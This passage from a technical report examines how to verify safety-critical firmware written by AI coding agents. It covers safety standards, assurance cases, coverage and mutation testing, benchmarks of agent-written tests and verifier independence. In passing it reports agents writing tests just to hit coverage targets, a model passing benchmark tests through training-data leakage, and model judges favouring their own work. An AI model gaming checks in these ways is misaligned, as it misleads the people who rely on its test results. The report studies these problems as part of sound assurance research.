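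| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | Class A to C, with C the strictest: the injury that the software could contribute to, allowing for safeguards outside it | Risk-management records, traced requirements and system tests for every class, with more evidence about the design and individual units for B and C |

The letters can mislead anyone who moves between industries, because A is the strictest level for an aircraft and the most lenient for a car or a medical device. Industries also set the level by different methods, which lead to different results. Under the car standard, a fault that the driver can easily correct gets a less strict level than one the driver cannot control. A charger that sets fire to a parked car at night would call for a stricter level on this factor, because the driver probably couldn't intervene.

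Despite these differences, none of the standards accepts the developer's word in place of records. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, says of ISO 26262 that "verbal statements are not enough". It also warns that full compliance is normally the minimum for a car part and doesn't by itself make the product safe.

### Fixed objectives or an argument

Unlike DO-178C, ISO 26262 requires a safety case. Holloway and Graydon quote a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance case is the same kind of argument applied to any important property, such as security or accuracy. Its central parts are a claim about the product, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also records the context in which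 the claim is supposed to hold and the assumptions behind it.

A small assurance case for the charger might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The charger stops the current within 100 ms of losing the temperature signal. |
| Context | Firmware version 1.4, with the thermistor and circuit board used in production. |
| Argument | The signal can be lost through a snapped wire, a short circuit or a failed sensor input on the processor. If the current stops in time after each of these, the claim holds. |
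| Evidence | An analysis of the sensor circuit that lists the three faults, and measurements on 20 chargers in which an engineer caused each fault in turn. The slowest stop took 70 ms. |
| Assumption | The list of three faults is complete. |

Writing out the argument lets a sceptical reader challenge it. Suppose the reader asks about a corroded connector. Corrosion adds resistance, which makes the reading too low, so a cell at 65 °C might read as 30 °C. The claim and the tests cover only a missing signal, so the cell can still overheat even though every measurement in the evidence is correct. The company now has to add a claim about wrong readings.

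DO-178C lists objectives but contains no such argument. The experts who wrote it judged that a developer who met the objectives would produce software of acceptable safety. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning, starting with Level D and adding what each higher level required. They often found it hard to see why the evidence supported the conclusion. They also found that the conclusion depends heavily on things outside the standard, above all the separate safety assessment and sound system requirements. If those are wrong, a developer can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver software that correctly implements the wrong requirements.

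With fixed objectives, developers know in advance what they have to produce, auditors can compare projects, and a company can't argue its way out of an inconvenient test. Fixed objectives suit familiar technology, where the profession already has a good idea of what goes wrong. An assurance case can fit an unusual product much better, and it lets a company use new methods without waiting years for a committee to revise a standard. But the company writing the case wants its product approved, and people trying to show that something is safe tend to find reasons to think it is.

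The loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 is the standard example of a failed safety case. In 2006, leaking fuel ignited while the aircraft was flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case for this type of aircraft was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

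The argument matters as well as the evidence. In the talk *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. The corroded connector illustrates one such danger, since a thousand more measurements of snapped wires would not have exposed it. For agent-written work, a company would probably do best to combine the approaches, with a fixed minimum of tests and records required whatever the argument, and a short written argument for the few claims on which people's safety depends. An agent could draft that argument fluently, but a person with no stake in its success should try to find its flaws.

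### What regulators will accept instead of DO-178C

The FAA and EASA have had to decide which parts of DO-178C are essential, because companies want to use components that other industries developed to different standards. For example, a graphics driver written for cars under ISO 26262 might be useful in a cockpit. In 2019 the two regulators set up a task force with industry to identify the underlying goals of DO-178C and of DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware. The task force produced 20 criteria for judging alternatives to these standards.

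| Part of the process | What the 20 criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Planning | Plans that people can follow consistently; agreement on them |
| Specifying | Complete and correct requirements; agreement on functions that emerge during development; a design consistent with the requirements |
| Building | Correct realisation of the requirements; control of each step from design to final product; documentation of how to use a hardware device |
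| Verifying | Verification against every requirement; detection of unintended functions |
| Handing over | Correct information for manufacture or loading |
| Special topics | Confidence in tools; bought-in hardware designs; configuration data; software that users can modify |
| Throughout | Feedback between stages; control of versions; control of changes; problem reports; independent assurance that people followed the plans |

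Each criterion has a reason and a list of points to check, marked with the safety levels at which they apply. The criterion on unintended functions applies to software at Level C and above. It requires the process to measure which parts of the product the requirement-based tests have exercised, then justify, test or remove the rest. `resume_charging` would therefore be a problem under any alternative that the regulators accepted, as well as under DO-178C. At Levels A and B, someone or something other than the producer also has to perform the checks.

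A standard that meets the criteria on paper must still go through several steps before regulators accept it. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024), which uses the task force's name for the criteria, sets out these steps. Industry first nominates a standard, and a working group compares it with the 20 criteria and lists the gaps. The regulators and companies then study real components or run pilot projects to see whether extra work could close the gaps at a reasonable cost. Only after further certification projects would the regulators write formal guidance that recognises the standard. The task force tried the first step on ISO 26262. The caution seems justified, because two standards can use the same words for quite different amounts of checking.

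The criteria exclude AI and machine learning, which the regulators say need new forms of "learning assurance". That phrase suggests they mean trained models inside the aircraft, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, whose behaviour nobody can trace to individual lines of code. An agent that writes ordinary C code for the charger presents a different problem, because the product contains only the code, not the agent, and people can trace, review and test that code. The exclusion doesn't state this distinction, so a developer would need to settle it with the authority while agreeing on the plans.

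Zietsman suggests applying aviation's rules to the agent's instructions as well. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, but its written instructions are a fixed document. Somebody can check whether they include a definition of finished work, a way to verify it and the conditions for revising the instructions. Zietsman reports that 37% of the AI governance documents in a companion study fell below a quality threshold, though that threshold is from Zietsman's own framework.

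A company that wanted approval for an entirely new way of developing software with agents would also have to make its method public. The 20 criteria apply only to standards and publicly available methodologies, and the regulators don't expect to use them to judge a private process while certifying one product.

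## How much can test results show?

Every standard in the last section calls for test results, and most software teams use them to decide what to merge. But a list of passes alone doesn't show whether the tests would have exposed almost any serious fault or very few.

### From requirements to coverage

DO-178C expects developers to derive tests from the requirements. For SW-2, which requires the charger to switch off within 10 ms of a reading above 60 °C, a tester chooses temperatures on both sides of 60 °C and uses the requirement to work out what should happen at each. If the tester took the expected results from the code instead, the test would confirm whatever the code does, even if its threshold were wrongly set to 65 °C.

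After running these tests, the developer measures structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. The order matters because a gap in coverage may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. An agent told to reach 100% coverage can write a test for each unexercised line, which closes the gap before anyone has investigated its cause.

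DO-178C uses three measures of test coverage. Level C software needs statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means every decision has come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

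The charger's main decision, for example, is to charge if connected and not (too hot or signal lost). Its three conditions can each be true or false, which makes eight combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Connected | Too hot | Signal lost | Charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

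Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a cell is connected, and the outcome changes, so that condition affects the decision. Comparing test 1 with test 3 shows the same for "too hot", and comparing it with test 4 shows it for "signal lost". A decision with ten independent conditions would need at least 11 tests for MC/DC, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full statement and decision coverage, yet firmware that ignored the temperature would pass both. The other two tests catch that error and subtler ones. If the agent had written "and" instead of "or" inside the brackets, test 3 would show the charger heating a cell that was already too hot.

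### Two faults that pass all four tests

Suppose the tester uses 25 °C for a cool cell and 80 °C for a hot one, and checks the current one second after each change. The firmware has two faults. Its limit is 65 °C instead of 60 °C, and it takes 300 ms to stop the current instead of 100 ms. All four tests pass, and the coverage report shows 100% MC/DC.

MC/DC treats "too hot" as either true or false, so coverage doesn't depend on the temperature at which the answer changes. It also doesn't depend on what the tests check. If the tester deleted every oracle and only ran the four cases, coverage would still be 100%. A test at 61 °C would expose the first fault and a timer would expose the second. A tester working carefully from the requirements would include both, but the coverage report doesn't show that they are missing.

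Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the agent had left out the lost-signal condition, the decision would have only two conditions, and tests 1 to 3 would achieve full MC/DC.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation analysis is a more direct way to find out whether tests would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant when at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

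Here are five mutants of a correct version of the charger's firmware, with the results of the same four tests.

| Change to the firmware | Killed? |
|---|---|
| "Or" becomes "and" | Yes, by test 3 |
| The check for a connected cell disappears | Yes, by test 2 |
| The "not" disappears | Yes, by test 1 |
| The limit becomes 65 °C | No |
| "Above 60 °C" becomes "60 °C or above" | No |

The suite has 100% coverage and a mutation score of 60%. The two surviving mutants show where to add tests, in this case at 60 °C and 61 °C.

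Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. If the firmware stores temperatures as whole degrees, for example, changing "above 60" to "61 or above" has no effect. The score should leave out these equivalent mutants, but often a person has to identify them. The method also takes a lot of computing time because the suite has to run again for every mutant. And because the mutants are made from the existing program, a high score doesn't show that the program is correct. If the code and the tests both start the 100 ms at the wrong moment, the tests can kill every mutant while the firmware remains wrong.

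Property-based testing helps with cases the tester didn't think of. The tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For the charger, the rule might be that the current is never on more than 100 ms after the signal passes the value for 60 °C. The tool then generates thousands of sequences of temperatures, connections and disconnections. A sequence that held a cell at 63 °C for long enough would expose the 65 °C limit. When the tool finds a failure, it usually tries to shorten the sequence to make it easier to understand. The tester still has to get the rule right.

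Fuzzing uses generated inputs too, but usually with a much cruder oracle. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and modify them to reach more. A fuzzer attached to the charger's data port might find a malformed message that few testers would think to try and that freezes the processor while the current is on. It wouldn't detect that the 65 °C limit is wrong, because the wrong limit doesn't make the firmware crash or hang.

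### Which scores predict caught faults?

Many teams set a target for test coverage because it is easy to measure. *Silent Success* (2026), a paper on checks that pass without establishing much, describes a 2014 study in which Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. Larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of the same size. They then found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection, and advised against using coverage as a quality target.

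Studies of real bugs have found a stronger link between coverage and test effectiveness than those that used mutants as the faults. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes work by Kochhar and other researchers on two large systems, where the correlation was moderate in one and strong in the other. Low coverage is still a good reason to worry, because a test can't catch a fault in code that it never runs, but high coverage deserves much less weight as evidence that the tests are effective.

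Mutation scores seem to be a better guide, though the evidence is mixed. In 2014, René Just and other researchers studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that suites that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after controlling for coverage. But about a quarter of the real faults had no counterpart among the usual kinds of mutant. Papadakis and other researchers later found that much of the correlation between mutation scores and real faults caught disappeared when they compared suites of equal size.

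In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both lines of research with AI-written tests. They had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage and mutation scores both helped to show which models wrote better tests. Among suites from the same model, coverage correlated only weakly with real-bug detection, typically below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A company that ranks one agent's test suites by coverage would therefore be ranking them largely by chance.

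The results were worse when the models worked from the buggy code. Coverage was no longer a reliable sign that the tests would expose the bug. The researchers couldn't use mutation scores at all, because mutation analysis starts from tests that pass on the existing code and so discards the tests that fail because of the bug. Anyone deciding whether to accept new code from an agent faces the same problem, since that code may also have bugs. Both scores are more useful for judging whether a test suite will catch bugs that later changes introduce into working code.

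### How strong are the tests that agents write?

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 real command-line programs and asked for complete test suites. The agents didn't see the programs. The researchers then planted an average of 74 faults in each program, each breaking one requirement, and counted how many the tests caught. In a separate exercise, the same agents wrote the programs from the same specifications.

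| Model | Planted faults caught | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |

The agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of what was in them. Their tests were nearly all correct but missed about half the faults or more. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications were probably not the main problem.

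Many of the missed faults appeared only with a combination of inputs that no test tried. One program had to accept several files at once, and the faulty version ignored the second. Sol tested it with a single file and missed the fault. In another case, the test ran the faulty code but didn't check the output closely enough. The program produced a script for the wrong command shell, and Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. Opus's tests alone caught 54% of the faults, and combining the test suites from three models raised that to only 59%.

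Other studies report higher figures. In Sion and April's experiment with three small services, the builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined tests that agents added while fixing bugs in real projects. These tests killed 68.1% of mutants in the code the agents had changed, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for tests the agents hadn't seen. The faults differ too much for a fair comparison between studies, and a mutation score of 80% means little unless the reader knows what kind of faults were planted. Egashira and colleagues chose hard ones, and 73% of the faults in their benchmark were each caught by exactly one reference test.

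People don't necessarily write stronger tests than coding agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports average mutation scores of 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's, 55% for Codex's and 57% for people's. Codex came close to the human score with an average of 58 tests, compared with 752 for people, so the number of tests in an agent's report is a poor measure of their strength.

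### The statistical limit

Even an excellent suite can't show that failures are extremely rare. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour in normal use. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failure-free hours, a statistician can set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

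If a company runs 100 chargers for 1,000 hours each without a failure, it has 100,000 hours of evidence, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 failures per 100,000 hours. If 100,000 customers each charge for two hours a day, the chargers run for 200,000 hours daily, and a failure rate at that bound would mean six failures a day.

For a large airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Even with a thousand test rigs running day and night, it would take 340 years. In principle, the count starts again whenever somebody changes the software.

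The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the tests reproduce real use, including rare combinations of events, and that the oracle detects every failure. Running the same deterministic test again under identical conditions adds almost no evidence.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, set out this problem in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. They also argued that it can't be avoided by having three teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Such a system might fail only when at least two versions are wrong at once, so multiplying their failure rates would give a tiny number. But the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

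Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different method. They showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, and then sees it run for n hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another n. A thousand hours without failure are a reason to expect roughly a thousand more, which is far short of a billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as a careful process or experience with similar products, could raise confidence somewhat, but they saw no way to quantify it that would justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

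This is why DO-178C requires reviews, traceability and analysis as well as tests. They can find faults that testing would reach only after an impractical number of hours. Static analysis, for example, examines source code without running it, so it can find a fault on a line that no test exercises. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for short checksum programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. A static analysis tool found between 13 and 67 violations in each program. The most common was an automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which in firmware can turn a temperature of −40 into 216. The models were older ones, and Umer used only one prompt. For a few critical properties, a developer may also be able to supply a formal proof.

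The thermal fuse that would lower the firmware's safety level also makes the target easier to test. Suppose the fuse fails to act once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the fuse and the firmware fail independently, the firmware can fail once per million hours and still meet a combined target of one fire per billion hours. Showing that would take three million hours without a failure, or about four months with 1,000 chargers. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here too, since a blocked air vent might overheat both the processor and the fuse. But engineers can examine a fuse and a vent, and the physical differences between a fuse and a program give some reason to think they fail independently.

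### Would a maintainer merge it?

Passing the tests also doesn't show whether a codebase's maintainers would want the change. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its solution passes hidden tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with human judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by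 that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this correction, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

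FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to build the maintainers' standards into the grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing criteria for their own projects. The criteria cover behaviour, the quality of the agent's tests, the size of the change and the readability of the code. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change for failing just one of them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

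In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test of the output would pass, but the solution failed a blocking criterion. If somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

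Lu and colleagues also run the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on the broken code hasn't detected the bug. This is like mutation analysis with a single mutant, the bug the agent was supposed to fix. Any team can do the same for a bug fix with very little effort.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that the reported bug also exists in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. The criteria are also partly matters of taste, and Cognition sells its own coding agent.

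Maintainers also miss problems. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition says its reviews frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. One automated audit found a security vulnerability.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, even though experts had already screened the whole benchmark in 2024.

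In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task left open. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the task description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Sion and April use the term "false oracle" for a test that rejects correct behaviour because it encodes the specification incorrectly. Both kinds of flaw also cause tests to reject correct solutions.

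The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, which were more likely than the rest to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated a lower rate of 5% to 10%.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from the project's later release. So a pass on a public benchmark can partly reflect what was in the model's training data. A company's private tests carry less of this risk, but they can contain the same kinds of false oracle.

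OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher did so in 4.1%.

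## How independent must the verifier be?

Weak tests and false oracles often come from how someone interpreted the specification. If the verifier and the producer interpret it the same way, a second check may add little. Finding a fault also achieves nothing if someone can suppress the finding.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Verifiers have technical independence when they took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools. They have managerial independence when a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and can report what it finds without the developer's approval. They have financial independence when the developer doesn't control their budget and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

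Suppose the engineer testing the charger's firmware has never seen it before but works for the manager who promised to ship on Friday. The engineer may well notice that the current takes 240 ms to stop, but the manager decides whether anyone else hears about it. An outside laboratory that the manager can't silence may still repeat the developer's mistake if it uses the developer's test bench and explanation of when the 100 ms begin.

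Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the software that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier. They propose replacing financial independence with incentive independence, meaning the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success. A verifier rewarded whenever a change is accepted has the same incentive as the builder, even if another company made the verifier.

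### The grades in practice

DO-178C sets a fairly modest bar for independence. Verification counts as independent if someone other than the item's author does it, or if a tool does an equivalent job, so two programmers at neighbouring desks can check each other's code. The standard requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. At the two lower levels, C and D, the objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance, in which someone checks that the team followed its plans. A programmer may therefore review their own code against its detailed requirements at Level C, but not at Level B.

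ISO 26262 grades the independence of the people who review, audit and assess safety work. I0 recommends a check by someone other than the person who did the work, and I1 requires it. I2 requires somebody outside the team who reports to a different superior. I3 requires somebody outside the department, with separate management, resources and authority over release. The overall safety assessment needs I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D.

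For the same kind of assessment, IEC 61508 requires an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. SIL 2 requires either a person or a department, and SIL 3 either a department or an organisation. The stricter option applies when the design is complex or new, or when the developer has little experience with similar designs. By that reasoning, a company's first safety product written by agents would probably need the stricter option.

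NASA's verification programme in West Virginia combines all three kinds of independence. Its engineers choose what to analyse, they answer to the agency's safety organisation, and NASA pays for their core work from agency-wide funds instead of the budgets of the missions they check. Few commercial teams could afford this, and even NASA reserves it for its more critical projects.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes five classes of independence, I0 to I4, for work done by agents. The labels look like those of ISO 26262 but mean different things. ISO's I1 requires another person, while Koch's I1 requires only a new conversation with the same model. The table gives the nearest equivalents, which match only loosely.

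| Koch's class | Who checks the work | Nearest grade in older standards |
|---|---|---|
| I0, self-check | The same agent in the same context | None; this is the producer's own check |
| I1, context-separated | An agent with a fresh context | None |
| I2, role-separated | A separate verifier with protected requirements and test inputs | A different person (DO-178C; I1 in ISO 26262) |
| I3, authority-separated | Someone with a confirmed identity who can't change the artefact, the policy or the criteria | A person outside the team (I2 in ISO 26262) |
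| I4, organisationally independent | A separate qualified person, team or organisation | A separate department or organisation (I3 in ISO 26262; the upper grades of IEC 61508) |

A second call to an AI model does not reach I3 or I4 just because it uses another prompt or another model. This seems right, because a developer who starts both agents can usually edit the verifier's instructions, rerun it until it approves, or ignore it. Koch also sets the minimum class separately for each critical claim. The charger company could accept a fresh-context check of the user manual's wording but have an outside laboratory check the shut-off time. The classes describe who holds which powers, and Koch reports no experiment on how many more faults each one catches.

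### Why separate work can fail together

Technical independence rests on the hope that people who work separately will make different mistakes. Some engineers have built whole systems on that hope through N-version programming, which uses the separately written, voting versions that Butler and Finelli warned about. Its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models produce code cheaply.

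*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the classic test of the idea. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they had good reason to trust.

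Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to shared mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. Studying at the same university didn't explain the pattern either, because versions from the two universities often failed together.

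Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, but not that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written software in its A320, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements. A verifier faces a similar trade-off. Talking to the builder can pass the builder's misreading on to the verifier, but some questions need an answer from whoever wrote the requirement. Knight and Leveson took questions by email and, when one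 revealed a flaw in the specification, sent the answer to every programmer.

### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

A mathematical explanation appeared a year before Knight and Leveson published their results, in Eckhardt and Lee (1985), *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Imagine all the programmers who might have received the job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. This is the difficulty of that input. If a company picks two programmers at random and they never communicate, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

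P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the answer that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely than independence predicts.

Suppose 90% of the charger's inputs are easy, with a failure chance of 0.001, and 10% are hard (perhaps sensor faults), with a failure chance of 0.1.

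- Average chance of failure: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109
- Joint failure if independent: 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012
- Actual joint failure: 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

The two programs fail together about eight times as often as independence predicts. Once the first program has failed, the chance that the second fails on the same input rises from about 1% to 9%, because the first failure suggests that the input is hard. A verifier and a producer can fail together for the same reason. For example, a snapped sensor wire is easy to forget when writing either the firmware or the tests.

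The result changes if the two people work by different methods, since what is hard by one method may be easy by the other. Littlewood and Miller worked this out for separately written programs in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. With difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the chance of joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

When the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

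*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to checking, using data from an experiment on railway signalling. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs, and 27 students looked for them by reading the code while 36 looked by testing it. About 15% of the readers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers. Another was missed by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. The results for all 16 faults can be used to calculate how many a pair of checks would miss.

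| Two checks | Faults missed | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two people test the program | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One person reads, another tests | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Readers did better than testers on average, but a reader and a tester together would miss fewer faults than two readers. This calculation assumes that the two people's results are related only through the difficulty of each fault, so real pairs could do worse. Still, it suggests that a company whose charger firmware has already had one AI code review would gain more from a bench test than from a second AI review.

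### Models that make the same mistakes

Two copies of a language model have much more in common than two students do, because they share all their training. Models from different companies also share some training, since they learn from much of the same public text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and other researchers compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

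Shashwat Goel and other researchers found the same year that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. Switching provider may therefore not be enough to get an independent check. Both studies relied heavily on standard test questions, though, and finding a fault in a program is a different task.

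Models can also favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models scored their own summaries of news articles above summaries that people judged equally good. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those written by people or other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger. A fresh context removes a model's record of having written the code, but it may not remove the preference. The study tested older models on summaries, so the size of the effect in current code review is an open question.

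### A fresh context against the builder's own tests

Sion and April measured whether a fresh context helps with code, and whether a different model helps further. They registered both hypotheses and the analysis method before the main experiment, so they couldn't choose a favourable test afterwards.

Sion and April used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the first, which stores documents and handles payments. To avoid relying only on their own idea of a fault, they had two other AI models write a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. The three services contained 46 planted faults (14, 17 and 15). Each fault passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

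Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier, also Sonnet 5.5 but in a new conversation, then wrote tests in two stages. It wrote the first tests from the specification, without seeing the code. Once those tests were final, it could read the code and received up to six mutants that its tests had failed to detect. When one of the verifier's tests failed, the builder learned the input, the result and the requirement at issue, but never saw the test, so it couldn't fit the code to that test. The builder could reject a failure report that contradicted the specification. Other versions of the experiment used only one stage, or used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the verifier.

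| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | False oracles | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, with the code from the start | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, both stages | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 |

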